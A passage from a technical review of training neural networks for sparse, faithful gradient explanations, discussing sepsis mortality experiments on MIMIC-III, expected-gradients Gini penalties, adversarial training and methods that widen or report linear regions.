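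The plain network used 8 features per case (AUC 0.943), the weight-penalised network 5 (0.961) and the gradient-penalised network 2 (0.994). Two is about right if the log-odds in a region were proportional to the product x₁x₂. The gradient would then be (x₂, x₁), and the smaller entry would be at least a tenth of the larger in 87% of cases, giving an average of 1.87 features. In a plot for one region, the gradient-penalised network's gradients were also the smallest and the closest to the axes, so one of the two features often dominated.

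This is strong evidence that the penalty can find local sparsity when it exists, although in a setting built for the purpose. The task also shows how much a correct gradient can leave out. The region markers decide which two features count, but small changes in them do not alter the class, so they are missing from the list. Suppose that a network has learned the rule perfectly and that no two regions share a pair. Fix the two listed features and draw everything else at random. The new case falls in the same region one time in six and keeps its class. Otherwise it keeps its class half the time, so the list's sufficiency is

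1/6 + 5/6 · 1/2 = 58%,

compared with 50% for an empty list.

### The sepsis task

The clinical task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital from a four-hour slice of intensive-care data in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital admissions. Ross and colleagues followed the procedure in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), which was developed for learning treatment policies. Raghu and colleagues selected patients who met the Sepsis-3 diagnostic criteria, of whom 15,583 survived and 2,315 died. They averaged or summed the readings in each four-hour window, dropped variables with too many missing values and filled the remaining gaps with values from the most similar records, which left 47 features. A coefficient can therefore refer to a laboratory value that nobody measured in that window.

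Ross and colleagues split the data by patient, so no one's records appeared in both the training and test sets. They also balanced the two classes, so the networks' predicted risks do not reflect the patients' actual risks.

The plain network's AUC of 0.708 was far below logistic regression's 0.809 because the network overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in the training data. The gradient penalty raised the network's AUC by 0.119 to 0.827, but the weight penalty also raised it to 0.816. It is more informative to compare the gradient-penalised network with the weight-penalised network and logistic regression, which it beat by only 0.011 and 0.018 respectively.

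It is hard to judge whether differences of that size are real because Ross and colleagues report neither error margins nor the number of test patients. Raghu and colleagues tested on 3,580 patients, of whom 13.7% died. With one prediction per patient in a test set like that, an AUC near 0.82 would have a standard error of about 0.012. The standard error of the difference between two models' AUCs is smaller when both are tested on the same patients, so the advantage over the weight penalty may be real, but a single pair of AUCs cannot establish it.

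The gradient penalty shortened the explanations to an effective number of 20 features, compared with 27 with the weight penalty and 35 with no penalty. But L1-penalised logistic regression had 23, and 20 is still a long list to read at the bedside. If the software showed only the three largest coefficients for a patient with 20 effective features, it would omit 17 that add up to at least 1.7 times the largest coefficient.

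### Gradients against laboratory values

For several laboratory tests, Ross and colleagues also plotted the gradient against the test's value and marked the normal range. Many laboratory values are dangerous when they are either too low or too high. Potassium, for example, can disturb the heart's rhythm in either case, so one would expect a good model's coefficient for it to be negative below the normal range and positive above it.

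In the gradient-penalised network, the coefficients often varied smoothly with laboratory values outside the normal range. The weight-penalised network's coefficients fell into a few distinct levels, close to the weights of logistic regression. They generally kept the same sign whatever the laboratory value, even where that was clinically inappropriate. The plain network's coefficients had little visible structure.

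The small number of levels is consistent with the weight penalty's tendency to remove hidden units, since a network with fewer units has fewer linear regions and so fewer different gradients. The fixed sign is a fault in the network's rule rather than in its explanation. A positive coefficient for a patient with dangerously low potassium could be faithful to the network and still mislead a clinician about the patient. This may be the study's best argument for the gradient penalty, because it concerns what the network learned and not just the length of the list.

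A second set of plots mapped the test patients along the two directions in which their data varied most and coloured them by the gradient for one feature at a time. The gradient-penalised network's associations for a given feature changed gradually across the map. Ross and colleagues infer from this smoothness that local linear approximations can give insight into the network's global behaviour.

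The plots are only weak evidence for that inference. Patients with higher lactate also differ in other ways, so a plot of gradients across patients does not show what the network would predict if one patient's lactate rose. Patients who are close together on the map may also be far apart in the 45 dimensions it omits. A direct test would measure the neighbourhood fidelity of individual patients' explanations.

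Ross later described the sepsis networks as more consistent with clinical knowledge. The published evidence for this is the researchers' own reading of the plots, so it concerns plausibility. On a two-dimensional problem, Ross also found that too strong a gradient penalty can push training toward places where the gradient can be zero, usually near the edges of the training data. In a hospital, those edges would include patients with the most extreme values. A short list for these patients might reflect a flat spot that the penalty created, and the sepsis study did not check for this.

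### Newsgroups and photographs

The gradient penalty did worst on the newsgroups. It cut the effective number of features from 4,167 to 35, but the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.820, below the 0.891 of unpenalised logistic regression. Ross and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not a useful assumption for these data. This is plausible because many words can each give a little evidence about where a post came from. They also note that the penalised network beat L1-penalised logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.798 with 38 features.

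The weight penalty reduced AUC less, to 0.862, but left 269 features. Each network was trained at only one penalty strength, so these results do not show which penalty would give better predictions at an equal number of features. However, they contradict the introduction's statement that the gradient penalty made explanations more concise "at no cost to accuracy".

On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely made the gradients sparser. Their effective number fell by less than 3%, from 1,472 to 1,432, while accuracy dropped by 1.6 percentage points. Yet the caption to a figure of sample images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 describes the penalised gradients as smaller, sparser and easier to relate to the images. This is consistent with the MNIST count, which fell from 408 to 166. For CIFAR-10, the visual impression probably comes more from the gradients being smaller than from there being fewer of them.

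In 2018, Ross used CIFAR-10 again with a different convolutional network and found that an L1 penalty on the gradients did not make them significantly sparser than a penalty on their squares did. Ross suggested that sparsity in the input features may be neither fully achievable nor desirable for complex images, because a single pixel means little.

More recent work is less pessimistic about whether it can be achieved. Lunk and colleagues measured sparser gradients in image networks after adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered within a small limit so as to mislead it. They also offer an explanation, for networks with one hidden layer and an objective closely related to adversarial training. Suppose the alteration can change every feature by up to a limit ε. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the best solutions approach a classifier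 that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f),

where α is a constant and the complexity is the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce f. The first term is an L1 gradient penalty. Before the limit, however, the objective restrains how far the output can move within a whole neighbourhood of each training case, and not only the slope at the case itself. That might be why it succeeded where the 2017 penalty did not, but no experiment has isolated this cause.

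### Missing measurements and later evidence

In the 2017 experiments, Ross and colleagues did not measure neighbourhood fidelity or sufficiency, report how results varied between training runs, or show the explanations to clinicians.

*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019), a later mortality study that also used MIMIC-III, provides some evidence on differences between training runs. The researchers trained groups of networks without an L1 gradient penalty on about a million records and on samples of 1,000, repeating each experiment ten times. For ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients averaged 0.9 on the full data and 0.8 on the small samples, where 1 means the gradients point along the same line. Explanations from ordinary training were thus fairly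 stable across runs.

But those explanations were not the only ones that fit the data. When Ross, Pan and colleagues penalised similarity between the networks' gradients, their average similarity on the full data fell to 0.3, yet the combined predictions had the same AUC of 0.750. One reason is that several measurements carry overlapping information. The ordinary networks tended to give creatinine a somewhat negative coefficient, which confused the two intensive-care clinicians who discussed the results with the researchers, because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. Blood urea nitrogen, which also rises in kidney failure, had a positive coefficient in the same networks. In one of the networks trained to differ, creatinine's coefficient was positive.

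This kind of overlap could matter more under an L1 penalty. If two measurements are nearly interchangeable, the penalty is about the same whichever one the network uses, so a second training run might list the other one. Nobody has reported whether the sepsis network's 20 features would recur if it were retrained. The two clinicians discussed the spread of gradients across all patients, so those conversations do not show how a clinician would use the explanation of a single prediction.

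Outside medicine, there is better evidence that penalising gradients can outperform penalising weights, at least for choosing features. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) used 12 datasets with added features that were pure noise, corrupted copies of existing features, or products of existing features. Each method ranked the features, and the researchers then trained new networks on the highest-ranked ones and averaged the results over ten random starts. Their gradient penalty groups each feature's gradients across all training cases, much as a group penalty groups a feature's weights, so it selects one set of features for all cases.

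The gradient penalty had a better average rank than both the group penalty on first-layer weights and LassoNet in all nine combinations of added features and type of network. When three quarters of the features were corrupted copies, for example, its average rank was 1.42, compared with 3.25 for the group penalty and 4.33 for LassoNet. These ranks measure how well a retrained network predicts, not whether the explanation of an individual case is short or faithful.

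No replication of the sepsis study appears to have been published. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) reported a later mortality experiment in which an L1 gradient penalty did poorly in both sparsity and prediction.

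## Is the gradient the right quantity to make sparse?

The mortality experiment in which the L1 gradient penalty did poorly was part of a broader argument against penalising gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) raised two objections in *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, the first version of their paper. First, a feature with a small gradient can still affect the output strongly, because the output may be flat at the patient's values and steep nearby. Second, an L1 penalty increases with the size of the effects as well as their number, so the network with the lowest penalty is not necessarily the sparsest.

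### Contributions instead of slopes

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, illustrate the first objection with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a penalty on the gradient is also zero there, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

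Integrated gradients, an older method on which both groups build, compares the patient x with a reference x′. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the difference in the feature:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + s(x − x′)) ds.

Here ∂ᵢf is the gradient's entry for feature i, and s is the position along the line. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference in output. In general, the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

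The result depends on the reference, and it is often unclear which reference represents a lack of information. Erion and colleagues therefore average over references drawn from the data, which gives expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x′ + s(x − x′))], with x′ a random patient and s uniform between 0 and 1.

If half the patients in the example have x = 0 and half have x = 2, the attribution at 2 is ½, because the output there is ½ above average. Explaining a trained network this way took about 200 random draws per case. During training, one draw per case at each step was enough in the image experiments, since the errors average out over many steps.

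In a linear model, however, a feature's expected-gradients attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the mean. A patient with average lactate therefore gets a lactate attribution of zero, even if a small rise in lactate would sharply increase the predicted risk.

A benchmark in the same paper shows how much the two quantities can differ. The outcome was a linear function of 60 independent features, so a well-trained network has nearly the same gradient everywhere, and that gradient is an almost perfect local linear explanation. One test replaced features by their means, starting with those the method ranked as raising the output least. Expected gradients scored 4.10, the plain gradient 0.04 and a random ranking −0.15. The gradient scored poorly because it does not indicate whether a patient's value is above or below average. In the version of the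 test that ignores signs, the gradient scored 0.90, expected gradients 0.94 and the random ranking 0.47.

The objection is a good one against taking a zero gradient to mean that a feature does not matter. It is weaker against penalising gradients when the software will display gradients, because expected gradients are a different quantity.

### What a Gini penalty rewards

To make a network rely on few features overall, Erion and colleagues average the absolute attribution of each feature over the patients. Calling these averages a₁, …, a_d, they add to the training loss a multiple of

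−Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (d · Σᵢ aᵢ),

which is minus twice the Gini coefficient of the averages. Suppose that one network uses a single feature out of ten, with an average attribution of 1, and another uses all ten, with 0.05 each. The L1 sizes are 1 and 0.5, so an L1 penalty favours the second network. The Gini coefficients are 0.9 and 0, so a Gini penalty favours the first. Nor can training lower the Gini penalty, as it can an L1 penalty, just by making the network respond less to everything.

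The Gini penalty also has a loophole, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the attributions. If two features have attributions of 2 and 1, the Gini coefficient is 0.17. If the larger attribution grows to 4, the coefficient rises to 0.30, although the network relies on the smaller feature as much as before. Erion and colleagues added an L1 term to keep the attributions small, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or sparsity.

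### The mortality experiment

The data came from NHANES I, an American health survey of the early 1970s, and covered about 13,000 people and 35 variables, including age, sex, vital signs, and blood and urine tests. Giving every category its own yes/no feature expanded the 35 variables to 118 features. The networks predicted whether each person would still be alive ten years later.

To simulate having little data, Erion and colleagues drew 100 people for training and 100 for choosing the penalty's strength, and tested on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times. For most penalties, they tried 121 strengths and kept the one with the best AUC on the second 100 people.

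They plotted the AUCs without tabulating them, but their supplement gives paired t statistics. Each is the average advantage of the Gini penalty on expected gradients over an alternative, divided by its standard error. A larger value means a more consistent advantage, though not necessarily a larger one. (The sparse group lasso combines the group penalty on a feature's weights with an L1 penalty.)

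| Alternative | t for AUC | t for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Sparse group lasso on all weights | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini on gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 on gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

The Gini penalty on expected gradients beat all of these on both measures, and the L1 gradient penalty was barely better than no penalty. Changing L1 to Gini while still penalising gradients closed much of the gap in sparsity (from 40.0 to 12.6) but little of the gap in AUC. Changing gradients to expected gradients while keeping L1 closed more of the gap in AUC (from 18.3 to 11.5) but less of the gap in sparsity.

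The sparsity comparison is partly circular because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity by the Gini coefficient of the average attributions, the quantity that the winning penalty maximises. The AUC comparison does not have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Gini penalty, varying only the attribution method. Among methods that need one gradient per case and step, the best used a ReLU network without bias terms. Multiplying all the inputs of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, without switching any unit on or off. Its gradient is therefore constant along the line from the patient's inputs to zero, and the integral reduces to xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x). Expected gradients needed about 32 references per case to match this method, and did slightly better with more. This supports the view that the penalty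 works better when the attribution is more accurate.

But a network without biases has a drawback for risk prediction. When every input is zero, its log-odds are zero, so it predicts a risk of 50%. If the inputs are standardised, this is its prediction for a person who is average on every input, and AUC would not reveal the error.

### Why the 2017 result was different

In the 2017 sepsis study, the gradient penalty gave shorter explanations and a slightly higher AUC than the weight penalty. In the mortality experiment, the L1 weight penalty came much closer to the best method than the L1 gradient penalty did.

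Erion and colleagues note that their gradient penalty aimed at global sparsity, whereas the 2017 penalty aimed at few features per patient. Yet the two penalties are the same. Theirs averages each feature's absolute gradient over the n patients and then sums over the features, and the order of summation makes no difference:

Σᵢ (1/n) Σₖ |∂ᵢf(xₖ)| = (1/n) Σₖ ‖∇f(xₖ)‖₁.

The difference lies in how they measured the result. Suppose one patient's gradient is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Each explanation has a single feature, but the averages are (½, ½), which have a Gini coefficient of zero. A network with short explanations that vary between patients would therefore score badly in the mortality experiment. The choice of penalty strength may have lowered the score further. If a strong gradient penalty harmed AUC, choosing the strength by AUC would favour a weak penalty and leave the gradients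 dense.

None of this explains the poor AUC. The small sample is a more likely cause. There were more features than training patients, and a gradient penalty, unlike a weight penalty, acts only at the training patients' own values. Expected gradients also sample points on the lines between patients. The sepsis networks learned from thousands of patients, so the gaps between training points would have mattered less. In the first version of their paper, Erion and colleagues also trained networks on the full survey. Networks with an L1 weight penalty, a sparse group lasso or the Gini penalty could reach an AUC of 0.85, and those with the Gini penalty were much sparser at that AUC. That comparison did not include a gradient penalty, so it is still unclear how much a larger sample would have helped one.

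The advantage of expected gradients may come from how they weigh features rather than from flat regions. They weigh features differently from the gradient even in a linear model, which has no flat regions. In such a model, a feature's average attribution is the size of its coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. After standardisation, that distance is 0.80 for a normally distributed measurement and 0.20 for a yes/no feature that is true of 1% of people. With equal coefficients, the rare feature therefore counts a quarter as much as the measurement in expected gradients, but equally in the gradient. Many of the 118 survey features were categories of this kind, and no experiment has separated this effect from the one in the original objection.

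The mortality experiment gives a hospital that wants to order fewer tests a good reason to prefer the Gini penalty on expected gradients to an L1 gradient penalty, at least when data are scarce. It is not evidence about whether the explanation displayed for one patient will have few coefficients. Gradient penalties are not always bad at global selection, however, since the grouped version outperformed penalties on weights in the benchmark by Cherepanova and colleagues.

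### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Adversarial training, mentioned earlier as a source of sparser gradients, is meant to make predictions robust. Suppose an adversary may change every feature of a patient by at most ε. A small change δ moves the output by about Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x). The adversary does the most damage by changing each feature by the full ε, in whichever direction its coefficient makes harmful, and the total movement is then

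ε · (|∂₁f(x)| + … + |∂_df(x)|) = ε · ‖∇f(x)‖₁.

For the invented intensive-care patient, with coefficients of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, changing each input by up to ε = 0.1 standard deviations can raise the log-odds by 0.16 and the risk from 5% to 5.8%. Training a network to predict well despite such changes therefore encourages gradients with a small L1 norm.

With cross-entropy, the loss changes by about this movement times the probability that the network gave to the outcome that did not occur. If p is the predicted risk of death, that probability is p for a patient who survived and 1 − p for one who died. It is 0.5 at a predicted risk of 50%, where the 2017 penalty vanishes, and only 0.05 for a survivor with a predicted risk of 5%. Adversarial training therefore restrains the gradient mainly where the prediction is uncertain or wrong, while the 2017 penalty acted mainly where it was confident.

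If the limit ε applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 attack) instead of to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ attack), the largest movement in the prediction is ε · ‖∇f(x)‖₂. Suppose two interchangeable features can produce the same predictions with a gradient of (1, 0) or (½, ½). An ℓ∞ attack can move the prediction by ε with either gradient. An ℓ2 attack can move it by ε with the first but only about 0.71ε with the second, so training against ℓ2 attacks favors spreading the effect across both features.

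Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) made the connection to short explanations early, in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse integrated gradients in a class of one-layer networks that includes logistic regression. They found the same effect experimentally in deep image networks, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Because they measured integrated gradients and a related attribution method, the sparsity they found was not due only to the network being flat at the inputs being explained.

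### A theorem and its limits

The theorem of Lunk and colleagues, introduced earlier, extended the theory from linear models to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their objective limits how far the output can move near each training case and includes ordinary weight decay with strength λ. This objective is the same as adversarial training when the loss is |f(x) − y| and a close variant of it when the loss is cross-entropy.

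The theorem assumes that the cases come from a bounded region with positive density everywhere. As the number of cases n and the number of hidden units m grow, ε must shrink to zero more slowly than both 1/√m and (log n)^(3/2)/√n, and λ/ε must converge to a positive constant. One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). Training must also come very close to the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee for a real network.

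In the limit, the L1 gradient term only selects among functions that predict equally well. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data in which both classes are equally likely inside a central square, so the data do not determine the boundary there. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary through the square, while adversarial training produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where only one feature matters.

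For a predicted risk, however, only one function has the lowest expected loss under the theorem's assumptions, because cross-entropy is strictly convex in the log-odds. With enough data the network approaches that function, no matter how many features its gradient contains. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect sparse explanations from a risk model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data. Any sparsity would have to come from limited data and an ε that stays above zero, and the evidence about those conditions is experimental.

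The experiments support the proposed mechanism. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with five random starts per setting, and examined published ResNet50 networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. In both cases, a larger ε gave gradients with higher Hoyer sparsity, and small values of ε made them sparser with little loss of accuracy. With ℓ2 attacks, the L1 size of the gradients changed, but their Hoyer sparsity did not rise and even fell as the attack limit grew. As noted earlier, weight decay did not raise Hoyer sparsity either, which fits the same mechanism but does not test an L1 weight penalty.

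Adversarial training and the objective in the theorem made the gradients sparser, but they were still far too dense for a clinician to read as a list. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell frogs from ships, the gradients had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20 and the objective in the theorem to 0.22. For comparison, 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution, one for each colour value in these images, have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, and more than 2,000 of them would count towards the effective number of features. In the ResNet50 networks, too, very few gradient entries were exactly zero.

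### Sparser but less stable

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training has mixed effects on the stability of explanations. When they added random noise to an image, the gradients of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks. But the gradients changed more in proportion to the change in output. The researchers measured this as the largest value, over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, of

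‖(∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)) / ∇f(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖,

where the inner division is feature by feature and z holds the network's scores for all classes. Lower values are better. The table compares ordinary with adversarial training on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNette). The removal score is the average drop in output as the highest-ranked pixels disappear, so a higher score means that the gradient is better at finding pixels on which the prediction depends.

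| Dataset | Accuracy | Gini coefficient | Output instability | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The instability measure may exaggerate the problem because it divides each change by the size of the coefficient. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as 200%, while a change from 0.80 to 0.82 counts as 2.5%. Sparse gradients have many tiny coefficients, and adversarial training also reduces the denominator by making the scores change less. The measure could therefore rise even if the few large coefficients that a short list would display stayed the same.

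To reduce this instability, Bhusal and colleagues averaged neighbouring values inside the network during adversarial training. The Gini coefficient stayed within 0.01 of its value without averaging, and the instability fell, although on CIFAR-10 only from 2.55 to 2.54. The method depends on pixels having neighbours, so it has no obvious equivalent for a table of laboratory values.

They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The students rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the explanation made them trust the classification, and the average rose from 2.0 with ordinary training to 3.1 with adversarial training. The removal score had changed by no more than 0.03 on either dataset, so the students probably preferred the maps mostly for their plausibility.

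## Does a sparser explanation describe the network more faithfully?

A network's full gradient gives the exact slopes at a patient's data point, however many of its entries are non-zero, so training with a gradient penalty cannot make it more accurate there. The penalty produces a different network, whose gradient is equally exact and may have fewer non-zero entries. Whether this sparser gradient is also more faithful depends on what the software omits when displaying it and on how far from the patient's data point the slopes stay the same.

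### Two sources of error

Suppose the software displays the gradient entries of a set S of features, and the patient's values then change by δ, with δᵢ the change in feature i. According to the list, the output should change by the sum of ∂ᵢf(x)·δᵢ over the listed features. The difference between the true change and this prediction is

f(x + δ) − f(x) − Σ_{i in S} ∂ᵢf(x)·δᵢ = Σ_{i not in S} ∂ᵢf(x)·δᵢ + r(δ).

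The sum on the right is the omission error, which comes from cutting the gradient down to a list. The remainder r(δ) is the linearity error, which even the full gradient would make, because the slopes change along the way:

r(δ) = ∫₀¹ (∇f(x + sδ) − ∇f(x))·δ ds.

If no feature moves by more than Δ, the omission error is at most

Δ · Σ_{i not in S} |∂ᵢf(x)|,

and it reaches this limit when every unlisted feature moves by the full Δ in the direction that its coefficient makes harmful.

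Sparsity reduces the omission error. In the earlier list, the seven omitted coefficients of 0.07 add up to 0.49. If Δ is half a standard deviation, the omission error is at most 0.245 in log-odds, enough to raise a risk of 5% to 6.3%. If the seven features move in random directions, the error is typically only 0.09. Had training reduced the seven coefficients to 0.01 each, the maximum error would be 0.035. But for a patient with 20 effective features, as in the gradient-penalised sepsis network, a list of three features omits coefficients that add up to at least 1.7 times the largest coefficient. If the largest is 0.8, the omission error could be 0.68 or more, and an error of 0.68 would raise a risk of 5% to 9.4%.

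Sparsity helps here only because the software leaves some coefficients off the list. If it displayed all 47, the omission error would be zero however dense the gradient was. An L1 penalty that merely halves every coefficient would halve the omission error, but it would also halve the reported effects.

The linearity error does not depend on how many coefficients are zero. For a change δ in the patient's inputs, the error is at most ½M‖δ‖² in a smooth network whose gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. In a ReLU network, the error is zero while the inputs stay in the same linear region. If the change crosses into one other region, the error equals the difference between the two regions' slopes in the direction of movement, multiplied by the distance travelled beyond the boundary.

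If the gradient contains different features for different patients, there must be some linearity error. For example, if one patient's gradient contains only lactate and another's only bilirubin, the gradient must change somewhere between them, so at least one of the two feature lists does not hold all the way between them.

### Two failures with nothing left out

In the earlier network with two hidden units, the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 0). This explanation has one non-zero entry and omits nothing, so its omission error is zero for any change in the input. If x₂ rises from 1 to 3, the explanation predicts no change, but the output goes from 2 to 2.5. The unit that computes x₁ − x₂ switches off when x₂ reaches 2, and the slope in x₂ is ½ from there to 3, which gives an error of ½.

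Even an empty explanation can be exact at a point and badly wrong nearby. Let the log-odds depend on one feature x:

z(x) = −3 + 60·ReLU(x − 0.45) − 60·ReLU(x − 0.55).

At x = 0 both units are off, so z is −3 and the risk is 4.7%. At x = 1 both are on and their slopes cancel, so z is −3 + 33 − 27 = 3 and the risk is 95.3%. The gradient is zero at both points. The whole rise happens between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, where the slope of z is 60. A patient at x = 0.44 also has a gradient of zero, even though an increase of 0.11 would raise the risk to 95.3%.

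A gradient penalty need not discourage such a cliff. If the training patients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of them lie on the cliff, and the average absolute slope is 6, the same as for a straight ramp from −3 to 3. The 2017 penalty multiplies the slope by |p − ½|, and since this factor depends only on the prediction, the ramp and the cliff again have equal penalties. If no training patient lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the cliff has no penalty, while the ramp's is unchanged. Among networks that fit such data equally well, the one with the cliff then has the lower penalty. A penalty on the squared slope would be lower for the ramp when patients are spread evenly (an average of 36 against 360), but it would also be zero for a cliff in a gap between patients.

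A line fitted to the network's outputs does better only if it is fitted over a wide enough neighbourhood. Sampling around x = 0 with normal noise of standard deviation 1 gives a coefficient of about 2.1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the cliff is 4.5 standard deviations away, so the coefficient is almost exactly zero.

### Reporting where the list holds

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which computes both the slopes and the boundaries of the current region for a ReLU network. The slopes come from the closed form described earlier. Within the region, each hidden unit's input is also a linear function of the features, so the condition that the unit stays in its current state is a linear inequality. Together these inequalities define the region, and OpenBox removes those that don't affect its shape.

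At (2, 1) in the two-unit network, the result would be a coefficient of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, valid while x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive. A reader could see that, with x₁ fixed at 2, the explanation stops being valid when x₂ reaches 2. For the cliff, the explanation at x = 0 would be a coefficient of zero, valid below 0.45. The reader would learn that the flat stretch ends at 0.45, but not what happens above it.

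The extra information makes the explanation longer. The sepsis network had 80 hidden units, so a patient's region could have up to 80 boundaries, and each may involve all 47 features. The region can also be too small to be useful, as in the credit network.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on very small networks, with ten hidden units, trained to distinguish either ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers. On 600 sampled images per task, OpenBox's linear models matched the network's predictions exactly, as the method guarantees. LIME's predictions differed from the network's somewhat for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The test compared predictions only on the images themselves, so it does not show which explanation is better for larger changes to them.

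They also trained networks whose weights had to be non-negative and sparse. The number of regions that the training images occupied fell from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers, while test accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. On a synthetic problem with two features, the number of regions fell from 266 to 41. With fewer regions, one linear model covers more cases, which improves neighbourhood fidelity if those are the cases of interest. However, the constraints were on the weights, not the gradient, and the experiment did not separate the effect of sparsity from that of non-negativity.

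### Training for steadier slopes

Instead of reporting the boundaries, one can train a network so that they lie further from the patients. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) did this as a defence against adversarial changes, after finding that the regions of normally trained networks were too small to give meaningful guarantees. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, pursued stable gradients for their own sake. If uⱼ(x) is the input to hidden unit j, the distance from x to the nearest boundary is

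minⱼ |uⱼ(x)| / ‖∇uⱼ(x)‖₂.

At (2, 1) in the two-unit network, the two ratios are 3/√2 and 1/√2, so the gradient is certain to stay the same for any change of length below 0.71. Maximising this minimum directly is difficult, so Lee and colleagues added to the loss a multiple of the average, over the hidden units, of

‖∇uⱼ(x)‖₂² + C·max(0, 1 − |uⱼ(x)|),

where C is a constant. The penalty makes each unit respond gently to the features and keeps its input away from zero, where it would switch.

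On handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues' penalty raised the median distance to a region boundary from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.030 when they accepted 97%. The relative gains are large, but the guaranteed distances are still small. In the ordinary network, each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region, and in the network with the widest regions the images still lay in 8,523. For a deep network trained on photographs, computing the distances took too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed within a small neighbourhood. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6%.

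This penalty does not favour sparse gradients. A network can have wide linear regions with a dense gradient in each, or a very sparse gradient that changes after a tiny step in the input.

A more direct approach is to train the network for neighbourhood fidelity. Plumb and colleagues' method, ExpO, samples points around each training case, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and adds the linear model's squared error to the training loss. Because ExpO uses only sampled outputs to fit the linear model, it does not assume that the network uses ReLUs. On held-out data, it improved fidelity considerably and accuracy slightly. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), a workshop paper on the same method, reports that fidelity improved by at least 25% on standard tabular datasets and on a medical classification task.

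Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study in which people changed features to bring a predicted price to a target. Most who preferred the ExpO network mentioned how well the change predicted by the coefficients matched the actual one, while most who preferred the ordinary network mentioned how quickly they reached the target. The comments suggest that people who act on coefficients can notice linearity error, at least when they see the new prediction immediately, which a clinician reading a list for one patient usually doesn't.

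ExpO protects only in the regions it samples. With noise of 0.1, a training patient at x = 0 would add almost nothing to the penalty for the cliff, while a patient at x = 0.4 would add a good deal.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose training with a larger learning rate to get steadier gradients without adding a penalty. Large steps tend to push training out of sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and into flatter ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the inputs. Under their assumptions, a larger learning rate gives, on average, an equal or smaller bound on the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs. These assumptions include that training has nearly converged to a stable solution, and that a ratio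 involving the sizes of the weights, the hidden activations and the activations' gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises.

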